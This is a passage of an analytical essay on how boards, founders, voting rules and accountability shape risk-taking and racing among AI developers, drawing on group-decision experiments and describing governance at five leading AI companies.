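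The accounts also conflict over joint bids in a contest. A greater desire to win should make a team bid more than an individual, but Sheremeta and Zhang's teams bid less. Better reasoning explains this more easily, although a team might also bid less because it dislikes risk. Economists find it harder to explain why groups whose members pay separately spend so much, since selfish members should have left the cost to others.

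The economic account is more plausible for AI companies because they release models repeatedly. When a rival releases a model, a company gets some evidence of how that rival has behaved and can respond with its own next model. A board that valued future profits could see a reason to compete less aggressively, even if it didn't care about its competitors.

But the teams in these experiments learned over several matches, each against a new opponent. AI developers are in something closer to one long match against the same few companies. In their first match, teams cooperated less than individuals, and teams that began by competing were slow to stop. If AI companies resemble those inexperienced teams, their boards may settle into a race before they learn how to avoid it. Directors have experience from other industries, and companies can talk to each other, which might help them learn sooner.

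The possibility of a decisive win weakens the case for cooperation whichever account is right. In Cooper and Kagel's game, a player who cheated a grim-trigger opponent lost 200 units over the match. A bonus of more than 200 for cheating first would make cheating profitable. If one release could decide the AI race, both a selfish board that reasoned well and a greedy one would have more reason to go fast. A serious risk of accidents could change this calculation. In Gong and colleagues' study, groups became more cooperative than individuals when losses were uncertain.

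Hidden progress has a similar effect because retaliation comes later. Suppose a player in the same game could compete for k rounds before its opponent noticed, earning 175 each time, and would then earn 75 per round. Cheating pays if

175 − 100δᵏ > 105

or, in other words, if δᵏ is below 0.7. With δ at 0.90, a delay of three rounds gives 0.73 and cooperation survives. A delay of four gives 0.66 and cooperation fails. Secrecy also gives a suspicious board more room to imagine that its rivals are already cheating.

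Cooper and Kagel always let players see what their opponents had done, and expect that teams might behave differently if they could not. Cason and Mui designed their main experiment around a related problem, where random events sometimes turned an intended act of cooperation into its opposite. An AI company faces both problems because it may miss a rival's secret project or mistake an innocent delay in sharing information for cheating. In the worked example, detecting a secret project after three rounds instead of four would make cooperation profitable again.

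## How discussion and voting rules change a group's appetite for risk

Wanting to beat a rival is different from being willing to gamble. A board may badly want to be first but still refuse a release that could ruin the company, while a founder who cares little about rivals may accept a high risk of failure in pursuit of a discovery. Economists measure willingness to take risks with gambles that depend on chance alone, so participants have no opponent to fear or exploit. These gambles also provide the closest thing to evidence about the left-hand column of the first table, where a director or a committee runs the only project of its kind.

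### From risky shift to group polarisation

Some experiments found that groups chose more risk after discussion than their members had favoured alone, which psychologists called the risky shift. *The Influence of Group Psychology on Network Cluster Behavior* traces this research to James Stoner's work on group discussion in 1961. Kogan and Wallach, however, reported results in 1966 suggesting that a group's decision averages its members' opinions, as Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005) recount in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*.

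Discussion tends to push a group further in the direction its members already lean. Moscovici and Zavalloni named this effect group polarisation in 1969, and the risky shift is one form of it. According to the review *Making better decisions in groups*, a group may take more risk than its members would alone if most of them like risk, and less if most of them dislike it. The review gives examples from courts, where jurors move towards harsher or more lenient verdicts after deliberating, and judges sitting together take more extreme courses of action than their initial preferences would suggest.

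Suppose the directors of two companies rate a proposed release from −5 (strongly against) to +5 (strongly in favour). Before discussion, the first board averages +1 and the second averages −1. These averages would stay the same if discussion only averaged the directors' opinions, but if it polarised the boards, they might move to +3 and −3. The boards would then be three times as far apart, but their combined average would still be zero, so discussion would not have made them more cautious or bolder overall.

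One explanation for why discussion changes a group's appetite for risk is that people are unsure of their own preferences and look to others for guidance. Another is that they hear new arguments. When four of five directors lean towards a release, most of the arguments will probably favour it, and the fifth director's objections get less time. Each director may reasonably become more confident after hearing reasons that the others had thought of.

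### Groups with money to invest

Bougheas, Nieboer and Sefton (2013), in *Risk-taking in social settings*, gave students at the University of Nottingham £1 in each of nine rounds and let them invest any amount of it. Each investment had a one-third chance of returning 3.5 times its value and was otherwise lost. Investing the full £1 raised expected earnings in a round from £1 to about £1.17, but carried a two-thirds chance of earning nothing.

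Nottingham researchers compared 69 students who decided alone with 48 groups of three, whose members chatted online and had to agree on an amount. The groups invested significantly more, as in an earlier experiment by Sutter at the University of Jena, whose instructions and software the researchers reused.

The groups may have been better at arithmetic rather than fonder of risk. They tended to invest more when members pointed out that investing paid more on average. If a successful investment had returned only 2.5 times its value, each penny invested would have been worth about 0.83 pence on average, and the same reasoning would have led groups to invest nothing. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a board would approve a release it expected to do more harm than good.

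Another 249 students could chat in groups of three but then made their own choices and kept their own earnings. Over the nine rounds, they invested no more on average than students who had talked to nobody, though members of the same group made more similar choices than strangers did. A chief executive who consults colleagues and then decides alone might make choices more like theirs without taking more risk. Groups that decided together had to agree and also shared the result, so the comparison cannot show whether the need to agree or the shared result made them invest more.

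People can also influence one another without any discussion. In *Does the risk-taking behaviour of a group influence individual risk-taking behaviour?*, Daneshi and Brass (2025) had 99 people inflate simulated balloons in a virtual room with five computer-generated companions. Participants generally took more risk when more of the companions were also inflating balloons, especially when those companions behaved riskily. A founder with no board might react similarly to other companies' releases.

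Groups take less risk than individuals in some tasks. In Gong and colleagues' protection game, groups were more cautious than individuals when losses were uncertain. A calculation of average costs can't explain their caution, because not paying for protection was cheaper on average. Players in that game faced an opponent and possible losses, whereas the Nottingham students were investing for a gain, and either difference might matter.

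### Hawkish advisers

In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) ran three large group experiments on foreign-policy decisions to test whether groups correct errors of judgement that make conflict more likely. They studied reactive devaluation (thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it), the intentionality bias (assuming that an adversary's actions are deliberate) and the tendency to take risks to avoid a loss.

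The researchers concluded that discussion does not reliably fix the problem. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette in *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that groups may be just as likely as individuals to move foreign policy in a hawkish direction. In the same article, Kertzer applied the findings to Ukraine, where he thought Vladimir Putin might accept more military risk because the invasion had gone worse than expected, and group deliberation would be unlikely to prevent this.

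A company that has fallen behind could face the same temptation. Suppose it will certainly lose 40 units of value if it delays a release for more testing. If it releases now, it has an even chance of losing 100 or nothing. The average loss from releasing now is 50, so delay is better, but people who hate to accept a certain loss may prefer the gamble. The experiments suggest that letting a board decide would not reliably correct this preference. But the experiments were about foreign policy, and directors who can be sued might look at losses differently.

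A group's membership may matter more than its discussion and voting rules. Kertzer (2022) uses records of 2,881 deliberations between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988 to argue that advisers' own attitudes to the use of force shaped what the country did, although the president had the final say. A chief executive's choice of senior staff might similarly affect how cautious a company is.

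### Five people and one release

Voting rules can change a group's decisions even if discussion changes nobody's mind. Suppose five people must decide whether to release a risky model. Each is 40 per cent likely to favour release, and each judges independently. If one of them decides alone, the chance of release is 40 per cent. A majority favours release if three, four or all five do, which has probability

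10(0.4³)(0.6²) + 5(0.4⁴)(0.6) + 0.4⁵ = 0.32

The second column of results below repeats the calculation for a group that leans the other way.

| Votes needed for release | Each person 40% likely to favour it | Each person 60% likely to favour it |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 92% | 99% |
| Two of five | 66% | 91% |
| Three of five | 32% | 68% |
| Four of five | 9% | 34% |
| All five | 1% | 8% |

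Majority voting exaggerates the group's lean, moving 40 per cent down to 32 and 60 per cent up to 68. This effect comes from counting votes, but an outsider who saw only the decisions of boards and of individuals could mistake it for polarisation.

The unanimity rule is extremely cautious here only because the model stays unreleased if the five disagree. Many companies work to a launch date, so suppose the release goes ahead unless all five agree to delay it. Each is 60 per cent likely to favour delay, so all five do so only 8 per cent of the time. The chance of release is then 92 per cent, the same as if any one of them could release the model alone. A company that wants a unanimity rule to make it careful therefore has to require unanimous agreement to release.

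If release would be a mistake, the 40 per cent is each person's chance of getting it wrong. A majority vote among five people would then be wrong 32 per cent of the time, and one among 101 people only about 2 per cent of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem says that large groups vote well in this way when their members are right more often than not and make independent mistakes. Real voters may not meet these conditions. *Groups, Group Members and Individuals* reports an experiment in which groups of three chose repeatedly between two risky options by majority vote, without talking. They did no better than individuals, and like individuals they based each choice on how the last one had turned out. Voters who all react to the same recent result will tend to make the same mistake, so their mistakes are not independent.

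### Five developers with no common vote

The first row of the table also describes five separate developers, each able to release such a model without asking the others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse situations of this kind. If each of N agents has probability p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be worthwhile, the probability that at least one of them takes it is

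P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

In their model, each agent's estimate equals the true value of the action plus a random error. The errors are as likely to be too low as too high, but whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of many estimates is usually too optimistic. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. A single agent acts wrongly 16 per cent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50 per cent, and with five it is 58 per cent.

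All the agents in this model want what is best for everyone and differ only in their estimates. The curse is therefore a separate danger from the race incentives described earlier, and it would remain even if no developer cared who came first. It also gives a reason to expect a fifth developer to add risk, whatever happens to the incentives of the other four.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so, and it took only one who expected little harm. The opposite problem to the curse arises when any one agent can block something useful, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can. In the table, a group whose members are each 60 per cent likely to favour a release approves it only 8 per cent of the time under unanimity. If the release would have been beneficial, the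 group loses that benefit the other 92 per cent of the time.

Agents can partly protect themselves without a vote. Each can ask what the action is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it, because its own decision matters only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an agent's estimate should be before it acts, assuming that true values vary around zero as widely as the errors do. The threshold is 0 for a lone agent, 0.54 for each of two agents, and 1 for each of four. In the earlier example, four agents using this threshold would take the harmful action about 9 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent.

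That remedy requires developers to know roughly how many others could act, to expect them to show the same restraint, and to care about the common good. Sharing evidence might help more, but it takes time, may not produce agreement and may reveal something dangerous. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the restraint altogether, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support it. A lone dissenter's action is valuable when the majority is wrong. The arithmetic supports restraint only when the action is likely to do more harm than good and others can't easily undo it.

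### When everyone makes the same mistake

The calculations so far assume independent judgements, but AI developers may read the same research, use similar tests and hire one another's staff. A simple model of this overlap has all five people share one judgement some of the time and judge independently the rest of the time. Each person is still 40 per cent likely to favour release.

| Chance of release | Always independent | Shared half the time | Always shared |
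|---|---|---|---|
| Any one can release | 92% | 66% | 40% |
| Majority rule | 32% | 36% | 40% |
| Unanimity needed to release | 1% | 21% | 40% |

As judgements become more alike, the voting rule matters less. Five separate developers are then less likely to produce a lone optimist than the formula suggests. But a unanimity rule protects much less than it appears to, because a director who might have objected shares the others' error.

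Discussion can itself make judgements more alike, as it did among the students in Nottingham who consulted one another. If directors talk before they vote, a unanimous decision may be weaker evidence of safety than five separate approvals. The company could record each director's opinion before the meeting. The directors could still share information afterwards, and the company would have a record of any doubts that disappeared during the discussion.

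### Powerful chief executives and large boards

Economists have looked for similar effects in companies. Sah and Stiglitz, whose theory Adams and colleagues build on, argued that larger groups reject more projects, both good and bad, because several people have to approve each one. A company in which one person decides should therefore have more great successes and more great failures.

Adams and colleagues tested this on 336 large US companies between 1992 and 1999. They treated a chief executive as powerful if he or she had founded the company, was the only executive on the board, or alone held the most important titles. The fifth of companies with the most powerful chief executives included both the best and the worst performers. Average returns, adjusted for stock market movements, varied about twice as widely among these companies as among the fifth with the least powerful chief executives.

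Founders made the most difference. Companies with a founder in charge had monthly returns about 22 per cent more variable over time, after allowing for the company's age, size, debt, industry and other factors. In industries where managers have little freedom, a chief executive's power had almost no effect on the variability of returns. AI companies probably belong with the industries where power did have an effect, since their managers make large choices about products and research with few established rules.

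More volatile companies might keep their founders for some other reason, such as being in a new and uncertain line of business. Adams and colleagues ran further tests and concluded that the data were consistent with power causing variability. But later research on US companies has given mixed results, and some suggests that dominant chief executives avoid risk.

Large boards seem to have the opposite effect to powerful chief executives. *Board size and the variability of corporate performance* (Cheng, 2008) found that companies with larger boards had steadier returns and profits. They also spent less on research and development and made fewer acquisitions, which is more direct evidence of caution than steady results. Cheng attributes the pattern to the greater compromise that larger boards need to reach agreement. *Corporate governance and risk-taking of Chinese firms* (Huang and Wang, 2015)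 found that Chinese companies with smaller boards had more variable performance and made riskier investments, though they weren't bolder in every policy.

A change in US stock exchange rules provides better evidence of cause and effect. In 2003, the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ began requiring most directors to be independent. *Board independence and the variability of firm performance* compares companies that had to change their boards with companies that already complied. Performance became steadier in both groups, but more so in the companies that had to change. The paper attributes this to less powerful chief executives and less risk-taking.

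Polarisation should work against this moderating effect. Zhu (2013), in *Group polarization on corporate boards*, examines the premium over market price that boards agree to pay for acquisitions. He argues that directors whose past experience inclines them towards a high premium will support an even higher one after discussion, and that directors inclined towards a low premium will support an even lower one. For example, directors who would each have offered about 50 per cent above the market price might together settle on 60 per cent. Zhu (2014), in *Group Polarization in Board Decisions About CEO Compensation*, applies the same argument to chief executives' pay.

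These findings are compatible if boards compromise when their members disagree and polarise when they agree, since members of a large board probably disagree more. If so, a founder who filled a board with like-minded people might get more extreme decisions than the founder would have made alone. The 2005 study does not support this idea, as it found no link between a chief executive's involvement in choosing directors and the variability of performance. However, it did not measure whether the directors thought alike.

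### Extreme is not the same as reckless

Powerful chief executives' results may vary more because some make unusually bold choices and others unusually timid ones, so the variation doesn't show that they take more risk on average. Adams and colleagues found that power had mixed effects on average performance, with founders doing better than other chief executives. The returns also reflect every kind of business decision, and nobody knows how closely they track the care a company takes to avoid accidents.

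Suppose half of all founders would accept a 2 per cent chance of disaster and the other half 18 per cent, while every board would accept 10 per cent. The average is 10 per cent for both founders and boards. If there were only one project in the world, putting a randomly chosen founder in charge instead of a board would leave the expected danger unchanged, but the project would be either much safer or much more dangerous than under a board.

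With five projects, the variation among founders raises the risk. The chance that at least one of five founders is the bold kind is 97 per cent. If the most reckless developer determines the danger, as in Polborn's 2025 model, the expected risk is 17.5 per cent with five founders and 10 per cent with five boards, even though the typical founder is no bolder than the typical board.

The evidence therefore gives some reason to expect a single decision-maker to be more extreme than a group, in either direction, but no reason to expect more caution. But someone who gained control of a leading AI company by making large bets that paid off is more likely to be bold. If three-quarters of the founders in the example were bold, their average would rise to 14 per cent, and one person in charge would be riskier than a board even without a rival.

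## When leaders answer to their own side

The founders in that example answer to nobody, but most chief executives have to explain their decisions to directors, investors and staff. In-group accountability is a decision-maker's expectation of having to justify a choice to members of their own group. In several experiments it has made people who act for a group more competitive, and it seems to be one of the main reasons why representatives compete.

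In their first experiment, Pinter and colleagues found that leaders who had to answer to their group competed more than people who played only for themselves. In their second, they compared accountable leaders with unaccountable ones and considered how prone each person was to guilt. Among guilt-prone people, unaccountable leaders competed less than accountable leaders and did not differ significantly from people who played only for themselves.

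The second result is about leaders who are prone to guilt, so it gives no reason to think that leaders in general would become cooperative once the group stopped watching. It also helps to explain the earlier finding that guilt-prone people compete more in a group when something reminds them of the other members' interests. Having to face the group reminds a leader of those interests, while a leader who does not have to face it can feel guilty about the opponent instead. A founder with full control resembles the unaccountable leader, but nobody has shown that founders are especially prone to guilt.

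### The prospect of a discussion

The 2015 experiment by Wildschut and colleagues shows how much depends on having to answer to a group rather than just belonging to one. The researchers led some students to expect a discussion of their choices with the two others on their side of the room, whether those two belonged to their group or were just other participants. (No discussion actually took place.)

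This expectation nearly doubled competition among group members, from 26 to 50 per cent (p = 0.011), but made no significant difference among students playing for themselves (from 17 to 14 per cent). The gap between groups and individuals was therefore 9 percentage points when choices were private and 36 when they were public (p = 0.041 for the difference between the two gaps).

Group members' belief that their own side wanted them to compete seems to explain much of this. The belief was about as common in private as in public (50 and 55 per cent), but the prospect of a discussion made it a better predictor of their choices. In the researchers' statistical model, it accounts for about 18 of the 36 points by which groups competed more in public, and for a small and uncertain amount in private. Students also estimated how many of the others would themselves compete, but the prospect of a discussion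 did not make this estimate a better predictor.

The researchers expected accountability to make individuals fairer, but it did not. They suggest two pressures may have cancelled out, since people may want to look fair but also think others expect them to look after themselves. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation for the group result, which is that someone who shares money with two people and is about to meet them has a practical reason to keep them happy, whatever the moral rules about loyalty.

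The experiment was small for a finding of this kind. It took place at a single university, and p = 0.041 is just below the usual threshold. The reported tests also seem to use 137 observations, although the 236 students formed only 118 pairs. The students were asked what the others wanted only after they had chosen, so some may have assumed that the others wanted whatever they had just done. Such an assumption would not easily explain why the belief was a weaker predictor when choices were private.

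But other research points the same way. Wildschut and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which group members competed more when they expected to discuss their decisions with their group. In studies of bargaining, representatives who had to answer to their own side made fewer concessions, used more aggressive tactics and were less likely to reach an agreement. A chief executive who negotiated a joint slowdown with a rival and then had to defend it to investors would be in a similar position.

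### Delegates who share a disaster

In a prisoner's dilemma, a leader who competes takes something from the other side. An AI disaster could hurt both sides, so colleagues might have more reason to press their leader to be careful. *Delegation and Public Pressure in a Threshold Public Goods Game* (İriş, Lee and Tavoni, 2019) tested delegates in a game with a shared loss, using 224 students at Sogang University in South Korea.

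Four teams each had 120 units and chose how much to contribute to a common target of 240. If they reached it, each team kept its remaining units. If they missed it, each team risked losing 90 per cent of those units. The probability of that loss was 55, 75 or 95 per cent, depending on the round.

Suppose the probability is 75 per cent. If every team pays 60, the target is met and each keeps 60. If nobody pays, each team can expect to end with 120 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.75), or 39. Paying is therefore better for everyone, but only if the others pay too. A team that pays 60 while the others fall short can expect to keep just 19.5. If π is the chance that the others pay their share, paying 60 is better than paying nothing when

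60π + 19.5(1 − π) > 39

which means when π is above 48 per cent. Like the stag hunt between developers A and B, the game turns on what each side expects of the others.

İriş and colleagues ran the game in three ways. In the first, 32 students played for themselves. In the second, teams of three each elected a delegate, who went to another room and decided for the team. In the third, the teammates went with their delegate, sat behind them and each sent a message suggesting how much to pay, which the delegate could ignore. Team members shared the earnings equally, and the researchers set the exchange rate so that each person had as much at stake as someone playing alone.

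The averages below cover six rounds. In three of those rounds, the students knew only that the target was equally likely to be 190 or 290.

| Who decided | Average total paid by the four teams |
|---|---|
| Individuals, for themselves | 166 |
| Delegates in a separate room | 149 |
| Delegates with teammates behind them sending messages | 115 |

The difference of 17 between individuals and the delegates in a separate room could be due to chance, but the difference of 51 between individuals and the delegates under pressure probably is not. When the probability of loss was 95 per cent, the second difference shrank to 30 and was no longer statistically significant. Pressure from one's own side may therefore do less harm when everyone can see that disaster is nearly certain, but the risk from a new AI system does not usually look that certain.

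On average, the teammates suggested paying about as much as teammates in the second version, whose written opinions nobody passed on. But when a delegate received two different suggestions, the lower one had more influence. Each extra 10 units in the lower suggestion was associated with about 3.4 more from the delegate, while an extra 10 in the higher suggestion was associated with about 1.4 more, which is not reliably different from zero. In 93 of the 192 decisions, at least one teammate suggested paying nothing, and in 63 of those the delegate paid nothing.

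Some delegates were less careful than the teammates they represented. With an uncertain target and a 75 per cent chance of loss, teammates suggested paying an average of 44 units and delegates paid 25. The gap was similar in the other two rounds with an uncertain target. Someone who saw only the delegates' decisions would have underestimated how much their teams were willing to pay.

İriş and colleagues think delegates feared wasting their teammates' money. If a delegate pays 60 and the group misses the target, the delegate has visibly lost money that a teammate had advised keeping. The researchers compare this with an experiment by Bolton, Ockenfels and Stauf, in which people chose lotteries on behalf of others and only advice to choose the safe option significantly influenced them. In a lottery, the option that protects a delegate from blame also carries less risk, whereas in the game with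 a shared loss, paying nothing protected delegates from looking foolish but made the disaster more likely.

A chief executive considering a long safety delay may face the same choice. If rivals don't slow down as well, directors can easily see the revenue lost to the delay, whereas the blame for a disaster caused by everyone's haste is spread across the industry.

The experiment introduced the teammates' presence and their messages together, so it cannot show which mattered. Presence alone may be enough. İriş and colleagues cite an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini in which a randomly selected group member made the decisions while the others watched passively, which made the decision-maker more aggressive.

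### Which leaders people elect

Accountability can also affect who becomes leader. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, let people vote representatives in and out during a game about preventing dangerous climate change. Each of 15 groups contained six "countries" of three people, with one representative per country. In another 15 groups, used for comparison, six people played for themselves.

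Each person had €40, and each group had to contribute half of its combined money over ten rounds. If a group failed, its members had a 90 per cent chance of losing everything they had kept. The groups played three such games.

In the first game, the researchers picked the representatives at random, so elections could not have influenced who they were. The representatives, watched by the members of their countries, still contributed less than people playing for themselves (p = 0.019). Five of the 15 groups of representatives reached the target, compared with nine of the 15 groups of six individuals.

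Voters then favoured the less generous representatives. Those re-elected after the first game had contributed significantly less than those voted out. After the second game there was only a tendency in this direction, but the winners of that election were more likely than the average player to have pledged less than a fair share. In 34 of 42 cases, a selfish representative who won re-election stayed selfish in the next game.

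Voters tended to favour candidates who were like them. People whose own pledges were selfish gave 71 per cent of their votes to selfish candidates, and people whose pledges were fair gave 79 per cent of theirs to fair ones. The winners therefore partly reflected the mix of voters. Shareholders, staff and a non-profit board might likewise choose quite different people to run the same AI company.

The selfish representatives didn't always cause a disaster, because others made up for them. In the first game, fair representatives covered the whole shortfall in 4 of the 15 groups, and by the third game they did so in 10. Milinski and colleagues describe this as a form of extortion, since a representative who refuses to pay more forces the others to choose between paying extra and risking everything. The selfish representatives and their countries earned the most.

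This kind of rescue works only if one side's contribution can replace another's. An extra €20 from one country makes up for a missing €20 from another, but safety work at a careful AI company may do nothing to fix a careless competitor's system. In Polborn's 2025 model, the least restrained system determines the danger, so careful developers could not compensate for a reckless one however much they spent. If an AI company elected tough representatives, hoping that others would pay for safety, those others might be unable to make up for its lack of investment.

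People may choose a different kind of leader when there is no other side. İriş and colleagues describe an experiment by Hamman, Weber and Woon in which groups of nine each elected a member to set everyone's contribution to a common fund. Most groups chose a generous person, who then made everyone contribute the maximum. That arrangement is closer to a committee running the world's only AI project than to a company in a race. The two experiments differed too much to compare directly, but together they suggest that a group may want a generous leader for a shared project and a tough one for dealing with outsiders.

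### Answering for results or for methods

The leaders in these experiments knew who would judge them, but leaders also need to know what they will be judged on. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias in judgement, has no effect or makes the bias worse. It distinguishes between answering for outcomes and answering for how one reached a decision. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes the two extremes. Under pure outcome accountability, evaluators look almost only at what someone achieved, while under pure process accountability they look almost only at how the person went about the decision. Most organisations use a mixture.

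When accidents are rare, outcomes are a poor guide to how careful an executive has been. Suppose a careful release has a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious accident and a careless one 5 per cent. After ten releases, the careful executive has about a 90 per cent chance of having had no serious accidents, but the careless one still has about 60 per cent. A board that looked only at accidents would often reward both equally. If it also looked at revenue, and the careless executive had released sooner, it would probably prefer the careless one.

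Laboratory research mostly favours process accountability. Patil and colleagues cite studies in which people who had to explain their methods searched for information more thoroughly, judged probabilities more accurately and were less likely to keep investing in a failing project. One suggested reason is that answering for results they can't fully control puts people under stress and may make them rigid, whereas people who answer for their methods know that a sensible approach will protect them.

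In three studies reported in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), people made judgements from several clues. Process accountability consistently gave better results than outcome accountability when the task was fairly simple, but not when it was more complex and people had to consider how the clues fitted together. Deciding whether to release a new AI model probably involves both simple tasks, such as checking that engineers ran every planned test, and complex ones, such as judging what an odd combination of results means.

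Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory results apply to real organisations. In most of the experiments, participants didn't know which methods their evaluators would approve of, so they had to think of an approach that almost anyone would accept. Employees usually do know, and can follow the approved procedure even when it is a bad one. An executive who has to show that a model passed a standard set of tests might make sure it passes them and check nothing else. The experimenters may also have treated people under process accountability with more respect, for example by inviting them to an interview, which may have helped as much as the accountability did.

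### Known and unknown audiences

Knowing what an audience thinks can change how people reason. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports an experiment in which 325 people gave their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition fees, capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants expected to justify their opinions to a liberal, some to a conservative and some to a person whose politics they didn't know. Others answered anonymously. The researchers also varied whether people wrote down their thoughts before or after committing to a position.

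The results supported three predictions. People who knew the audience's views shifted their stated views towards them. People who didn't know the audience's views thought more self-critically, weighing different sides of an issue and anticipating objections. People who had already taken a position and had to defend it spent most of their effort finding reasons they were right.

The last reaction could be dangerous in a company that has announced a release date. Tetlock and colleagues describe an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers were most likely to commit more resources to a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. A board that wants an honest assessment of a model may therefore need to ask for it before the chief executive has promised anything.

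Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said people think more self-critically when they expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. A chief executive's usual audience rarely meets these conditions. Executives know that investors want growth, and the company has often made its plans public. Auditors or regulators might come closer if they became involved early enough and executives could not guess what they wanted to hear.

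Experienced professionals try to please their audience too. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. In an AI company, a safety team might similarly give most space to the findings it expects executives to welcome.

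*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), which discusses intelligence analysts, mentions other ways audiences differ, such as whether they tolerate dissent and how strongly they react to a success or failure. So it makes little sense to ask whether leaders should be more accountable without saying to whom. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, accountability increased competition because people thought their own side wanted to win. Making an AI executive answer more often to investors or employees who care mainly about being first would probably also increase competition.

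### If the group wants caution

The same reasoning implies that a leader who answers to a cautious group should become more careful. If a board cared more about avoiding an accident than beating a rival, a chief executive who expected to face its questions might delay a release that he or she would have approved alone. Groups sometimes favor caution, as they did in Gong and colleagues' protection game when losses were uncertain.

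No published experiment appears to test this directly. A direct test would give some leaders a group that clearly wanted restraint and others a group that clearly wanted to win, and would vary whether the leaders had to answer to their group. Wildschut and colleagues measured what students thought their side wanted but did not control it. Tetlock and colleagues varied the audience's views and found that accountability pushed people in opposite directions depending on whether the audience was liberal or conservative. Their participants, however, were only giving opinions and had no rival.

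The closest evidence from a contest between groups is a 1999 study by Gelfand and Realo, which Wildschut and colleagues summarise. In negotiations between groups, accountability made representatives more competitive if they had individualistic values and more cooperative if they had collectivist ones. Accountability to a group can therefore encourage cooperation. But the study compared representatives with different values rather than groups with different wishes, and negotiators can reach a deal in ways that players in a prisoner's dilemma cannot.

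The behavior of the delegates in South Korea gives a rough idea of how united a cautious group would have to be. In the regression by İriş and colleagues, a delegate whose two teammates both suggested paying 60 units would pay about 29 more than one whose teammates both suggested paying nothing. If only one teammate suggested 60, the delegate would pay about 8 more, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. The researchers did not choose what the teammates suggested, so these figures are associations. If executives respond the same way, a board that agreed on caution could slow a company down, but one impatient director might undo most of that influence.

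## Who can slow an AI company down from inside

A cautious board can slow a company down only if it has power over the executives and those executives can't take the staff and the work elsewhere. At five leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), executives make the routine decisions about models. The companies differ mainly in who can overrule or replace those executives.

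| Company | Who decides on a model | Who appoints them | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from a safety group | The company's board, which the OpenAI Foundation appoints | The board, and the Foundation's safety committee |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff | The board appoints the chief executive, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board | The board and the Trust |
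| Google DeepMind | Executives and internal safety councils | Google's management | The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company |
| Meta | A leadership team under Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, and a board that he can replace |
| xAI, also called SpaceXAI | Elon Musk and his executives | Musk | The board of SpaceX, which Musk can replace |

### Founders who hold the votes

Meta and xAI come closest to the first table's case of a founder with full control. A company can sell shares with few votes to the public while its founder keeps shares with many. Zuckerberg held about 61 per cent of Meta's votes in 2025, and Musk holds most of the votes in SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026. Either man could replace directors who tried to delay a model against his wishes, or delay one himself without persuading anyone.

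Larry Page and Sergey Brin have a little over half of Alphabet's votes between them, so they control its board only when they agree. Neither is chief executive of Google DeepMind. Under Google's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils approve the company's response when a model reaches a warning level for dangerous capabilities. These councils are less independent than an outside board.

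Anthropic gave its seven co-founders a special share when it sold stock to the public in November 2026. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and each founder has one vote on how to use it. Four founders can therefore outvote all the public shareholders on those matters. This makes founder control a group decision, unlike at Meta, which Zuckerberg controls alone. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), if most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses if the number of remaining founders stays below three for 90 days.

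### Trustees and a safety committee

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders' share, controls most of Anthropic's board. It elects and can remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. In October 2026 they were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a physicist, with a fifth seat empty. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

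The Trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly. It would have to elect directors willing to do so, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Before the share sale, an empty seat could weaken this indirect power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the Trust was entitled to elect four of seven directors but had left one seat vacant. If its three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three had voted against, Amodei would have broken the tie.

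The Trust also depends on other people's cooperation. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on the board's nominations committee. On thezvi's reading of the share documents, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. In October 2026 loops noted that the founding agreement was not public, which makes the Trust's independence hard to judge.

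Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about whether a model's risks are acceptable, then inform the board and the Trust. They need explicit approval from both bodies only if their case relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that the company adds little danger because its rivals are already creating it.

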